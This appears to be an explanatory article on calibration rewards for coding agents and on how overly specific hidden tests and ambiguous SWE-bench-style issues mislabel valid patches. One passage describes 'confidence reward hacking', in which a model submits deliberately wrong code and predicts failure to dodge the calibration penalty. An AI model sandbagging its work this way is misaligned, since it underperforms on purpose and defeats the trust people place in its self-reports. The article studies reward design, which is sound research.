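# Overly specific tests and underspecified tasks as sources of false negatives when models are rewarded for judging their own code

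## How hidden tests come to judge a model's prediction about its own code

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads files, runs commands and then submits a change to the code, called a patch. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. For code, the score usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the changed software and check how it behaves.

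Trainers can also ask the model for the probability that its patch works, and score that number against the results of the same tests. An accurate probability would help people who receive code from an agent know when to trust it. But tests sometimes fail a patch that does everything the task asked, either because a test checks a detail that nobody told the model about or because the task description allows several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one. A model that gave such a patch a high probability of working then loses reward, even though its prediction was correct.

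### From a GitHub issue to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that many such tasks still follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. Users report bugs and request features in "issues". Developers respond with "pull requests", which are sets of changes that the project's maintainers review and merge if they approve. A careful developer includes both the change that resolves the issue and new tests that check it.

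Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran each remaining pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

In each task the model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests or the developers' own change (the reference fix), which averages 33 edited lines. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, explains the two groups of hidden tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in, so they check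 whether a patch resolves the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch breaks the rest of the software. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 tests of existing behaviour, but in 60 per cent of tasks, whether the issue counts as resolved depends on a single fail-to-pass test.

The format works well in one of OpenAI's examples. A user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. Any repair that fixes the reported crash will pass, and the reviewer found no problems with the task.

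Other tasks are less clear-cut, because developers write these tests alongside one particular fix. Jimenez and colleagues expected models to find solutions that differ from the reference fix, and considered that freedom a strength of the benchmark. But the check for admitting a task runs the tests only on the old code and the reference fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this shows a patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will.

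SWE-bench is a benchmark, but tasks built the same way are now used for training. SWE-Gym, the collection that Zhang and colleagues audited, has 2,438 of these tasks, and a patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, says such tasks are a major source of synthetic training data because automated pipelines can build and run the tests at scale. The pass or fail result serves as the label, a proxy for whether the patch works.

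### Why anyone rewards the prediction

Self-assessment is the model's own statement, as a probability or a plain yes or no, about whether its patch works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe what a reliable one would be good for: a team could accept the patches with high estimates automatically and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. The estimates they collected were not reliable. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches by another copy of itself on 100 tasks, it put the chance of success at 73 per cent on average, and 35 per cent passed. (Some of that gap may be the tests' fault.)

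Ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to close such a gap, because its reward doesn't depend on what the model claimed. A failed patch scores 0 whether the model promised it would work or warned that it might fail. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages confident guessing, and cites earlier findings that well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident when trained this way.

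Predictions are calibrated if the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that nine in ten of the patches given 0.9 pass. A model whose patches pass 35 per cent of the time could give every patch 0.35 and be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would be useless for telling a good patch from a bad one. The Brier score also penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so lower is better. The model that always gives 0.35 would score about 0.23, while a model that predicted every outcome correctly and with certainty would score 0.

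Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the ordinary reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With *a* for the label (1 or 0) and *q* for the stated probability:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

If a patch passes with probability *p* and the model predicts *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given patch, this is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The average reward is then *p*², so a patch that is more likely to pass earns more on average. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

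The reward must keep its pass-or-fail term. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its chance of success, *p*, loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is zero when *p* is 0. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success would lose an average of 0.24 by trying its best, but nothing by submitting deliberately wrong code and predicting failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward permits it. They find that RLCR does not permit it, though a version that weighted the Brier term more heavily than the pass-or-fail term would.

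Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages of text. RLCR cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.37 under the ordinary reward to 0.03. Accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 62.1 per cent with RLCR and 63.0 per cent with the ordinary reward. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

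In both of those domains, the label comes from comparing an answer with a known correct one. For a patch, the label comes from the hidden tests, so *p* is the chance that the patch passes them. This differs from the chance that the patch is correct when the tests reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones.

### One prediction, four outcomes

A model might submit a patch with a stated probability of 0.9. The patch is valid if it does what the task description asks, on a reasonable reading. Whether it passes the hidden tests is a separate matter.

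| | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid patch** | Correct label. Brier score 0.01, RLCR reward 0.99 | **False negative.** Brier score 0.81, RLCR reward −0.81 |
| **Invalid patch** | False positive. Brier score 0.01, RLCR reward 0.99 | Correct label. Brier score 0.81, RLCR reward −0.81 |

When a valid patch passes, the model receives 1 for the pass, minus 0.01 for the small doubt it expressed. When an invalid patch fails, the model loses 0.81, the penalty RLCR is designed to impose for misplaced confidence. When an invalid patch passes, the model receives 0.99, part of which rewards its unfounded confidence.

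The problem for self-assessment is in the top right cell, where the model correctly predicts that its patch is good but receives −0.81, the same reward as for a confident prediction about a broken patch. Under an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the model would already have wrongly lost 1 point for the code. RLCR subtracts a further 0.80 for the prediction, whereas a model that predicted 0.1 for the same good patch would have lost only 0.01. The two rows of the table are identical because the formula doesn't account for whether the patch is valid.

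Overly specific tests and underspecified task descriptions can both cause hidden tests to reject valid patches. Zhang and colleagues found a test that rejects correct fixes in 55 per cent of the SWE-Gym tasks whose tests they judged. Weak tests produce the opposite error by accepting invalid patches. In the same audit, a patch to the data library pandas passed every original test while ignoring an argument it should have used. A valid patch can also fail because of a faulty test environment rather than the content of the task. Rerunning the tests exposes some of these faults, so the checks in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) require stable results over eight reruns.

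### How far the practice is documented

Published work contains all the parts of this arrangement, but seldom in one place. Kaddour and colleagues scored models' self-assessments against hidden tests on repository tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares models' ratings of their own SWE-bench patches with the results of the official test suite, on issues that a weaker model had failed to solve. Both studies use these comparisons only to measure self-assessment, not to train models.

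For training, the nearest case comes from Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder, a collection of self-contained programming problems with tests, and compared the ordinary reward with RLCR and two other calibration methods. On code, RLCR lowered the expected calibration error from 0.182 to 0.075, but it also lowered accuracy from 58.1 to 55.3 per cent. The stated probabilities clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, so the team's own method takes confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of asking for a number in text. Several members of the team work at Alibaba's Qwen unit, so people inside a model developer have at least experimented with rewards of this kind, though this does not show that a released model was trained with them.

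Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, also used DeepCoder, but with a different reward. Their model sees two of its own solutions side by side and gives each a score, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A score earns reward only if it is within 0.2 of the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). They added this rule because without it the model gives every solution a safe 0.5. False negatives distort this reward too, since a score of 0.9 for a good solution that the tests wrongly fail earns nothing, while a score of 0.1 earns nearly full reward. Besides improving the model's judgement, the training raised its first-attempt success rate on three coding benchmarks by 2.7 to 8.7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. They used SWE-bench only to evaluate the side-by-side comparison, and with a different model.

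Other published schemes vary parts of this setup. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards a model for correctly judging its own solution, but takes the label from a reference answer instead of tests. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends the idea to agents, with a confidence estimate at every step and a reward that depends on whether the whole attempt succeeds.

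On repository tasks, the better-documented practice is to train a separate judge. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a second model, called a verifier, reads the agent's patch or its record of work and predicts success or failure. SWE-Master replaces the verifier with a model that simulates the test run. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related practice at OpenAI, in which the model writes a second output after its main answer and trainers reward that output only for honesty. This honesty concerns matters such as whether the model hacked a test or violated its instructions, rather than whether it correctly predicted that a patch would pass.

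Nobody appears to have published work in which a model states a probability for its own patch on a task made from a GitHub issue and earns reward when the pull request's tests agree. Developers disclose little about their reward designs, so the lack of published work is only weak evidence that none of them does this. Contest-style problems like those in DeepCoder specify which outputs are correct, so their tests should rarely reject a correct program. Zhang and colleagues observe that false negatives on repository tasks arise from details the issue leaves out. The calibration that Fan and colleagues achieved on DeepCoder is therefore a poor guide to what the same reward would do on repository tasks.

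## Tests that demand details the task never states

A hidden test is overly specific if it enforces a detail that neither the task description nor the repository's conventions determine. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, propose a thought experiment for identifying such tests. In it, competent developers who work in the repository each write a correct fix after reading the task description, but without seeing the tests or the reference fix. The tests are overly specific if any of these fixes would fail them, and fine otherwise.

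Whether a test is overly specific depends on which fixes count as correct. Aggarwal and Hu count a fix as correct only if it handles the reported problem and closely related inputs, and a competent developer could plausibly write it from the description. They exclude contrived fixes, fixes that ignore part of the description and fixes that repair only the literal example. Without these limits, almost any test would count as overly specific, because someone can always invent an odd program that technically solves the problem but fails the test.

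A detail counts as settled if the description states it or leaves only one reasonable choice, or if existing code or convention decides it. An issue can mention a function without settling every value the function should return. A task counts as flawed if even one assertion (a single check within a test) demands an unsettled detail, because a patch must pass every test to be labeled correct.

Aggarwal and Hu turn the question into a scale from 1 to 4, with an invented example for each score:

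| Score | What the hidden tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Directly specified | The behaviour in the description, almost word for word | Issue: `q.clear()` leaves items in the queue. Test: the queue is empty after `q.clear()` |
| 2. Reasonably specified | Also details that a careful reader would infer | Issue: `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. Test: also checks that −2.5 gives −3.0 |
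| 3. Mildly overspecified | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | Issue: an unknown export format should give a clear error. Test: requires one exact message |
| 4. Significantly overspecified | How the developers wrote the fix | Issue: saving a user with an emoji in the name crashes. Test: calls a private function and requires it to replace the emoji with "?" |

Scores of 3 and 4 both mean that some reasonable fix would fail. They differ in what the test requires, and neither measures how many correct fixes fail. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the human reviewers who screened SWE-bench in 2024, tried to capture that with an older scale from 0 to 3. A 1 meant that the tests accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones, and a 2 meant that they may reject some reasonable ones. OpenAI discarded tasks rated 2 or higher.

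### Why developers write such tests

The tests in a pull request need to show that its change works and catch later changes that break it. A test can call a new helper function by name because the same pull request adds that function. Nobody on the project has a reason to run the tests against an alternative fix that was never merged.

OpenAI warned reviewers about this in its 2024 instructions, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, repeats the point that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard that any implementation could meet. The audit adds that issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The tests reflect the outcome of the exchange, but the model gets only the first message. In one scikit-learn task, the hidden test requires a deprecation warning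 with the exact wording that the developers settled on only while discussing the pull request.

### What the tests pin down

In the plainest cases, the tests require a name that the task never mentions. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and its companion pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the annotations that declare, for example, that `a` is a string, and wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses the resulting task, pylint-4551, as an illustration. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and a hidden test file imports that function by name. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before any test in the file has run. A patch that puts the same logic somewhere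 else, or gives the helper another name, can therefore produce exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail, which is a 4 on the scale.

The test is fine for pylint itself, because the name `get_annotation` became an ordinary part of the code once the pull request was merged. Debian's *test_utils.py*, a copy of a much later pylint test file, still calls the function directly. The name is a problem only when the test is used to grade someone who has never seen it.

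Tests that check the exact wording of error messages, which users can see, cause the same problem. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy in which a user asked for an exception that identifies which required columns are missing. The hidden test compares the wording of the message, which begins "TimeSeries object is invalid", so an equally informative message that is worded differently fails.

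The test for django-16667 requires a specific return value. Django is a framework for building websites, and its `SelectDateWidget` lets a visitor pick a year, month and day from menus. Slak, in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, reported that a visitor could crash a page by submitting a very large year. The ticket describes the crash and its cause, but neither the ticket nor its comments specify what the widget should return instead.

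The existing code suggests what the widget should return. When a date is invalid, the widget catches the error and returns the submitted numbers joined by hyphens. It already handles the year 10,000 this way, since Python's dates stop at 9999. Much larger numbers raise a different error, `OverflowError`, which the code doesn't catch. The natural fix is to add that error to the existing handler. For the year 9223372036854775808, month 12 and day 1, the widget would then return "9223372036854775808-12-1". The reference fix instead adds a second handler that returns "0-0-0", and the hidden test requires that string.

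*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examines the patches that 15 coding systems submitted for this task. Thirteen extended the existing handler, but none of the 15 passed. Gerek and colleagues also had an AI agent read the repository as it stood before the fix and write a checklist of what a good patch should do. A second model then marked each patch against the checklist. The nine patches that extended the handler and touched no other file scored 1.0. The reference fix scored 0.773, losing marks for not returning the usual fallback. A checklist written and marked by models is weak evidence alone, and Gerek and colleagues found marking errors on other tasks. But extending the handler here takes a one-line change, and a reader can see that it stops the crash and treats the huge year like any other invalid date.

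Scoring django-16667 on the scale is harder. "0-0-0" is a specific value that a caller can observe, which suggests a 3. It could also count as a sentinel, a special value that signals an exceptional case, and Aggarwal and Hu give sentinels a 4.

A test can also run a different part of the code from the one the user complained about. Django's `add` filter joins two values inside a page template. Paroz reported in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string* that the filter returned an empty string when one of the values was a "lazy" string. A lazy string is a placeholder that produces its text only when needed, and Django uses them for translations. A developer could repair the filter by converting lazy strings to ordinary ones before joining them.

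The commit that closed the ticket, Django's *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, makes its change at a lower level, so that the `+` operator works on every kind of lazy object. Two of its tests join strings through the filter, and a repair inside the filter passes both. A third test doesn't use the filter and checks that two lazy integers, 4 and 5, add up to 9. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, the repair inside the filter fails this test, so the task, django-13794, is marked as a failure even though nobody had asked for lazy integer addition.

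In sympy-18199, the extra requirements come from other issues. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses the answer 0 when *p* divides *a*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function, which, according to the pull request's summary, now supports composite (non-prime) values of *p*. The task description includes only the missing-zero issue, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

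Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch in a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, where one pull request closed three issues but the description covers only one. They call this "scope creep" and also use the term for pull requests that add features or fix bugs the issue doesn't mention. In the Sphinx task, the missing requirements are in documents the model never receives, so reading the description more carefully wouldn't help.

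### Narrow and wide tests

Much of the discussion uses OpenAI's vocabulary, which has changed. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called tests "narrow" if they enforce particular implementation details and so reject many working patches, and "wide" if they check for functionality that the description doesn't mention. Its examples were pylint-4551 for narrow tests and sympy-18199 for wide ones. The "0-0-0" test is also narrow. The django-13794 test is wide because it checks addition of lazy integers, which nobody asked for, and narrow because it does so only because the developers chose to fix the problem at that level.

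In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". It defines an underspecified prompt as one that omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and a solver could not reasonably infer. Under this new term, the fault lies in the description rather than the test. Either view of sympy-18199 is defensible, since the benchmark's maintainers could fix the task by removing the tests for the two extra issues or by adding those issues to the description.

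The change matters when people compare audits. Aggarwal and Hu's thought experiment covers both narrow and wide tests, because a correct fix of the stated problem fails either kind. Looking only at "overly strict tests" in OpenAI's later audit would leave out the wide ones.

### Borderline cases

Suppose an issue requires a function to reject negative lengths but doesn't name the exception, and the hidden test checks for a `ValueError`. Python programmers normally raise `ValueError` for an argument of the right type with an unacceptable value. Aggarwal and Hu place standard exception types at 2. The wording of the error message is harder to guess, as in the Astropy task, because dozens of wordings would be acceptable.

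The line between 2 and 3 is harder to draw than this suggests, as Aggarwal and Hu's example of a 2 shows. In it, the issue says `round_half(2.5)` should return 3.0, and the test also requires −2.5 to become −3.0. That follows if the function rounds halves away from zero, but another common rule rounds halves up, which turns 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −2. A developer who adds 0.5 and rounds down would fix the reported bug and fail the test. Unless the rule is specified elsewhere in the repository, this example looks like a 3. Scorers have to think of the alternative rule before they can see that the test excludes it.

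Another difficulty arises when a reasonable alternative exists but almost nobody chooses it. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models score tasks on the scale, and checked the models on 94 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three human reviewers had found no problem with the tests for any of these tasks, and at least 90 per cent of the top 30 entries on the public leaderboard had solved each one, with patches that differed from one another. Both models still scored four of the tasks at 3 or higher. The tests for these four tasks fix choices that the description leaves open, such as the order of a list after duplicates are removed, an exact error message or the shape of an array.

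Aggarwal and Hu count these four as false alarms, but by their own definition the models may well have been right. The instructions told the models to give a 3 or 4 if a reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice the test expects. Aggarwal and Hu also concede that widespread success on a task shows only that agents converge on the expected choice, and that a reasonable alternative may still exist.

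The definition asks whether any reasonable fix would fail. The damage to a training label depends on how often that happens, which is a conditional probability:

false-negative rate = P(patch fails the hidden tests | patch is valid)

If 95 per cent of a model's valid patches for some task happen to return a list in the expected order, and nothing else goes wrong, the false negative rate is 5 per cent. On django-16667 it is close to 100 per cent for systems that extend the existing handler. Both tests are overly specific, but the first does little harm. The rate depends on the model as well as the test. If the model started ordering its lists differently, more of its valid patches would fail the first task with the same test.

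### Unstated conventions

One can object that professional developers don't receive complete specifications either. A maintainer expects contributors to notice how the surrounding code names things, reports errors and formats output, and may well send back a patch that ignores these conventions. A benchmark that spelled out every such detail would be easier than real work and would no longer show which details a model fails to infer on its own. On this view, a failing label is correct when a model breaks an obvious convention.

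The objection holds when the convention can be found in the repository, because the model can search all the files and is expected to. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each task's repository so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from genuine gaps in the description. The models that scored tasks for Aggarwal and Hu saw only the description and the tests, which the two list as a limitation because a model without the repository may flag a detail that an existing convention settles.

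A model can't find the required detail in the codebase if the pull request invented it. The old pylint code contains no function called `get_annotation`. The test file does import a function called `get_visibility` from the same module, which is a hint, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess the name. But a developer couldn't tell from the local naming style that the fix must contain a separate helper at all. According to OpenAI's instructions to reviewers, the most common problem came from new functions, variable names and error messages that first appeared in the reference fix. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who had audited that whole benchmark, complained that tests requiring exact class names measure whether a model can "read maintainers' minds" or has memorised the names.

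Models do sometimes remember the missing detail from training. The Django task django-14725 requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned this from published material about later versions, and it could not have inferred the parameter from conventions in the old code.

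A professional in the same position would pick a sensible name and write tests that use it. If the maintainer preferred another name, they would say so in review, and the professional would change it in a few minutes. The model has no reviewer to ask, so it fails the whole task if its name doesn't match the one the tests expect.

In some tasks, a patch that follows convention fails the hidden test. On django-16667, the 13 systems that reused the existing handler did what a maintainer would normally want. There is also a practical reason to return what a visitor typed, since a user had complained in an older Django ticket that the same widget cleared all its fields if the year was missing. In django-11790, a login form had lost the HTML attribute that limits the length of a username. The hidden test requires the form to store that limit as the integer 255. A patch that stores it as the text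 "255", as Django's own `CharField` does, produces the same HTML but fails.

A patch can also fail because it follows the issue. Another Django user wanted a read-only field to display valid JSON, a common data format, and suggested calling an existing function. A patch that does so fails because one test includes a value that JSON cannot represent. In pylint-4661, a user asked the developers to follow a standard and explained that it puts a program's data under `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 leaderboard entries passed. On these tasks, a developer who follows the repository's habits or the user's words is more likely to fail, despite having better reason to be confident in the patch.

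## Task descriptions with several reasonable readings

A task is underspecified if its description leaves open a choice that affects the label. Every issue leaves some choices open, but most of them don't affect the label. In its 2024 instructions to reviewers, OpenAI distinguishes "what" a solution must achieve from "how" it does so, and leaves the how to the engineer. For example, a description doesn't need to mention variable names unless a hidden test checks for a specific one.

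An overly specific test and an underspecified description are therefore often the same mismatch between what the tests require and what the description states. Either naming `get_annotation` in the description or rewriting the tests to check only the finished diagram would make the pylint task fair.

Ambiguity matters more when the description leaves the goal unclear. Developers who interpret the goal differently will build software that behaves differently. A behavioural test then has to reject some of their solutions or accept so much that it no longer checks anything. Loosening the test can't make the task fair until someone specifies the goal.

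### The ignored `copy` parameter

The description of the task scikit-learn-14520 has more than one reasonable reading. Scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and its `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into a table of numbers in which a word counts for more if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Its `transform` method had a `copy` parameter. According to scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer*, this parameter controls whether the method works on a copy of its data or overwrites the original.

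A user read the source code and opened an issue titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer". The issue, which OpenAI reprints, links to the parameter and then to a later line that uses `copy=False` whatever the caller asked for. The user ends by asking "Is there anything I am missing?" and doesn't request any particular change.

The hidden test calls `transform` with `copy=True` and requires a deprecation warning, which tells programmers that a feature will disappear in a later version. The warning must contain the exact sentences that the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request, which the model never sees. A developer who had only the issue could reasonably consider at least four responses:

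| Response | Why a developer might choose it | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the parameter by passing on the caller's value | The title complains that the code ignores it, and the documentation explains what it should do | Fails, because no warning appears |
| Remove the parameter | It has no effect, so it only misleads people | Fails, because `transform` no longer accepts `copy=True` |
| Deprecate the parameter | It has no effect, but existing programs may still use it | Fails unless the wording matches |
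| Correct the documentation and leave the code alone | The user may have missed something, and the fixed value may be deliberate | Fails, because no warning appears |

The code gives some grounds for choosing among these readings. `transform` takes raw text and builds its own table of word counts before weighting them, so nothing else in the user's program holds the data that would be overwritten. Copying the table first would use more memory and change nothing else. A developer who works this out has a good reason to deprecate the parameter. Another might follow the title literally and pass the caller's value along, a tiny change that does no harm and makes the documentation true.

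Removing the parameter outright is harder to defend. According to scikit-learn's *Version 0.22* release notes, a change that breaks the public interface must go through a deprecation period of two minor versions. The maintainers followed that rule by deprecating `copy` in version 0.22, for removal in 0.24. A model could use this rule to work out both version numbers in the required message, but not the sentences around them. It could also pick the wrong kind of warning, because the test requires Python's `DeprecationWarning`, while scikit-learn switched to `FutureWarning` for its deprecations in that same release.

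A looser test that accepted any deprecation warning would pass patches that deprecate the parameter in different words. It would still fail patches that honour the parameter, because these run without a warning. The old code also runs without a warning and returns the same numbers, so a test of the method's output and warnings that accepted both readings would pass the unmodified repository and couldn't serve as a fail-to-pass test. To make this task fair, someone would have to state in the description that the parameter should be deprecated and also relax the check on the wording.

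### A description that contradicts its tests

In another task, the description has only one reasonable reading, and the tests reject code that follows it. The task comes from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It involves a method, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that writes a table-of-contents entry as formatted text. OpenAI reports in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that the description specifies the output down to the individual space and its examples put one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two.

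OpenAI calls such a description "misleading" and separates it from underspecified ones. On the scikit-learn task, a model could at least detect that the user's request is unclear and lower its stated probability of success. The OpenLibrary description contains no sign of ambiguity, so a model that compares its output with the examples character by character has good reason to be confident. But code that follows the instruction is certain to fail, so the model could pass only by carelessly departing from it or by recalling the project's real code.

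### What a careful reader can settle

The reviewers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI in 2024 scored the clarity of each issue from 0 to 3 and scored its tests separately. OpenAI told them to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the whole codebase but can't ask anyone for clarification. It also told them not to read the discussion below the issue or follow external links.

| Score | Meaning |
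|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires |
| 1 | There are some blanks to fill in, but there is a sensible interpretation |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what a successful solution would look like |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand the request without further information |

The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as their example of a 2 for task descriptions and of the worst score for tests, so OpenAI regarded both its description and its tests as faulty.

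The difference between a 1 and a 2 often depends on the repository, since a convention in nearby code can settle what the issue leaves vague. On the scikit-learn task, the project's conventions count against removing the parameter, but even a careful reader can't tell whether to honour it or deprecate it.

Some gaps also become apparent only when a model looks beyond the description. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave models tasks with deliberate gaps and let them ask questions. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", which sounds clear until the model looks for a time limit and finds none. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11 per cent when it had only the description. A reviewer who reads only the issue text can thus flag gaps that the code fills and miss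 gaps that only the code exposes.

Even reviewers who have the code disagree about how clear an issue is. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenAI's published scores with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Alpha for issue clarity was just over 0.2, far below the 0.67 that the paper treats as the minimum for reliable labels. Seven researchers then scored 840 SWE-Gym tasks for the paper on the same scales, with two people on each task and regular meetings to discuss conflicts. Their weekly agreement on clarity was still only 0.24 to 0.46.

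Oliva and colleagues conclude that whether an issue is well specified is inherently subjective. But some of the disagreement may have arisen because reviewers lacked knowledge that would have settled the question. Agreement about the tests was unusually high in a week dominated by a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project whose subject they didn't know well.

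### Three standards of validity

When experts can't agree on whether a description is clear, a patch can still be valid or invalid, but only relative to a standard. At least three standards are plausible, and the patch that honours `copy` is valid under some but not others.

One option is to count a patch as valid if it satisfies some reasonable reading of the task description. This patch would be valid because the issue describes a method that ignores a parameter, and after the patch the method no longer ignores it. This standard judges the model only on information it had. But someone must still decide which readings are reasonable, and the low agreement among reviewers suggests that this is difficult.

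Another option is to judge a patch by what the maintainers wanted. They wanted to get rid of the parameter, so a patch that gives it a purpose is invalid, however well written. The practical argument for this standard is that a project gains little from a patch its maintainers won't merge. But the maintainers may not have decided what they wanted until they discussed the pull request, and the model has to work from the earlier issue. The hidden test is also a poor measure of what they wanted, because it rejects a patch that deprecates the parameter in slightly different words, which a maintainer could have accepted after a one-line edit.

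Under a third standard, a patch is valid if most competent developers would take the same approach given the same issue and repository. Nobody appears to have polled developers about `copy`, so the label for the patch that honours the parameter is unknown. It would be invalid if, say, seven in ten would look into the method, see that copying is pointless and deprecate the parameter. Under a strict majority rule, a sound patch can also become invalid just by being less popular. Aggarwal and Hu avoid this in their thought experiment by asking only whether a competent developer could plausibly write the fix. This standard is close to the textual one, and the patch that honours `copy` would probably count as valid again.

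Two auditors could agree on every fact about this task and still count its false negatives differently, depending on whether they judge patches by the task description or by what the maintainers wanted. The test fails both the patch that honours the parameter and the patch that deprecates it with different wording. Both failures are false negatives under the description, but only the second is one under the maintainers' wishes.

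The right self-assessment also depends on the standard. If a stated probability means "this patch does what the text says", a model that has handled the parameter correctly should give a figure close to 1. But people who receive a patch usually want to know whether it does what they had in mind. By that standard, a model that identifies several readings should give a lower figure, because it may have chosen the wrong one, and some of the penalty for a confident prediction on an ambiguous task is justified. None of the penalty is justified on the OpenLibrary task, because the model had no second reading to consider.

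### Letting agents ask

A human contributor who came across the `copy` issue could ask the maintainers which change they wanted. Several research groups have given coding agents a similar option. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had already judged clear enough, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each as a vaguer summary. The paper compared agents given the full issue, agents given only the summary, and agents given the summary and required to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue.

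Asking questions raised the number of solved tasks for every model, by up to 74 per cent over working from the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89 per cent of what it achieved with the full issue, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was about 80 per cent. Two older open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 59 and 54 per cent. Part of the gain came from extra help, because the simulated user could also name the files that needed changing if an agent asked.

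These results have limited relevance to tasks like scikit-learn-14520, because the simulated user can only restore details that GPT-4o removed from a clear issue. When a question goes beyond the original text, the user replies that it doesn't have the information. An agent that asked whether to honour or deprecate `copy` would get that reply, because the answer was in the pull request's discussion. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that naturally vague issues contain more code snippets and error messages than their summaries do. They avoided natural examples because these have no verified full version for comparison.

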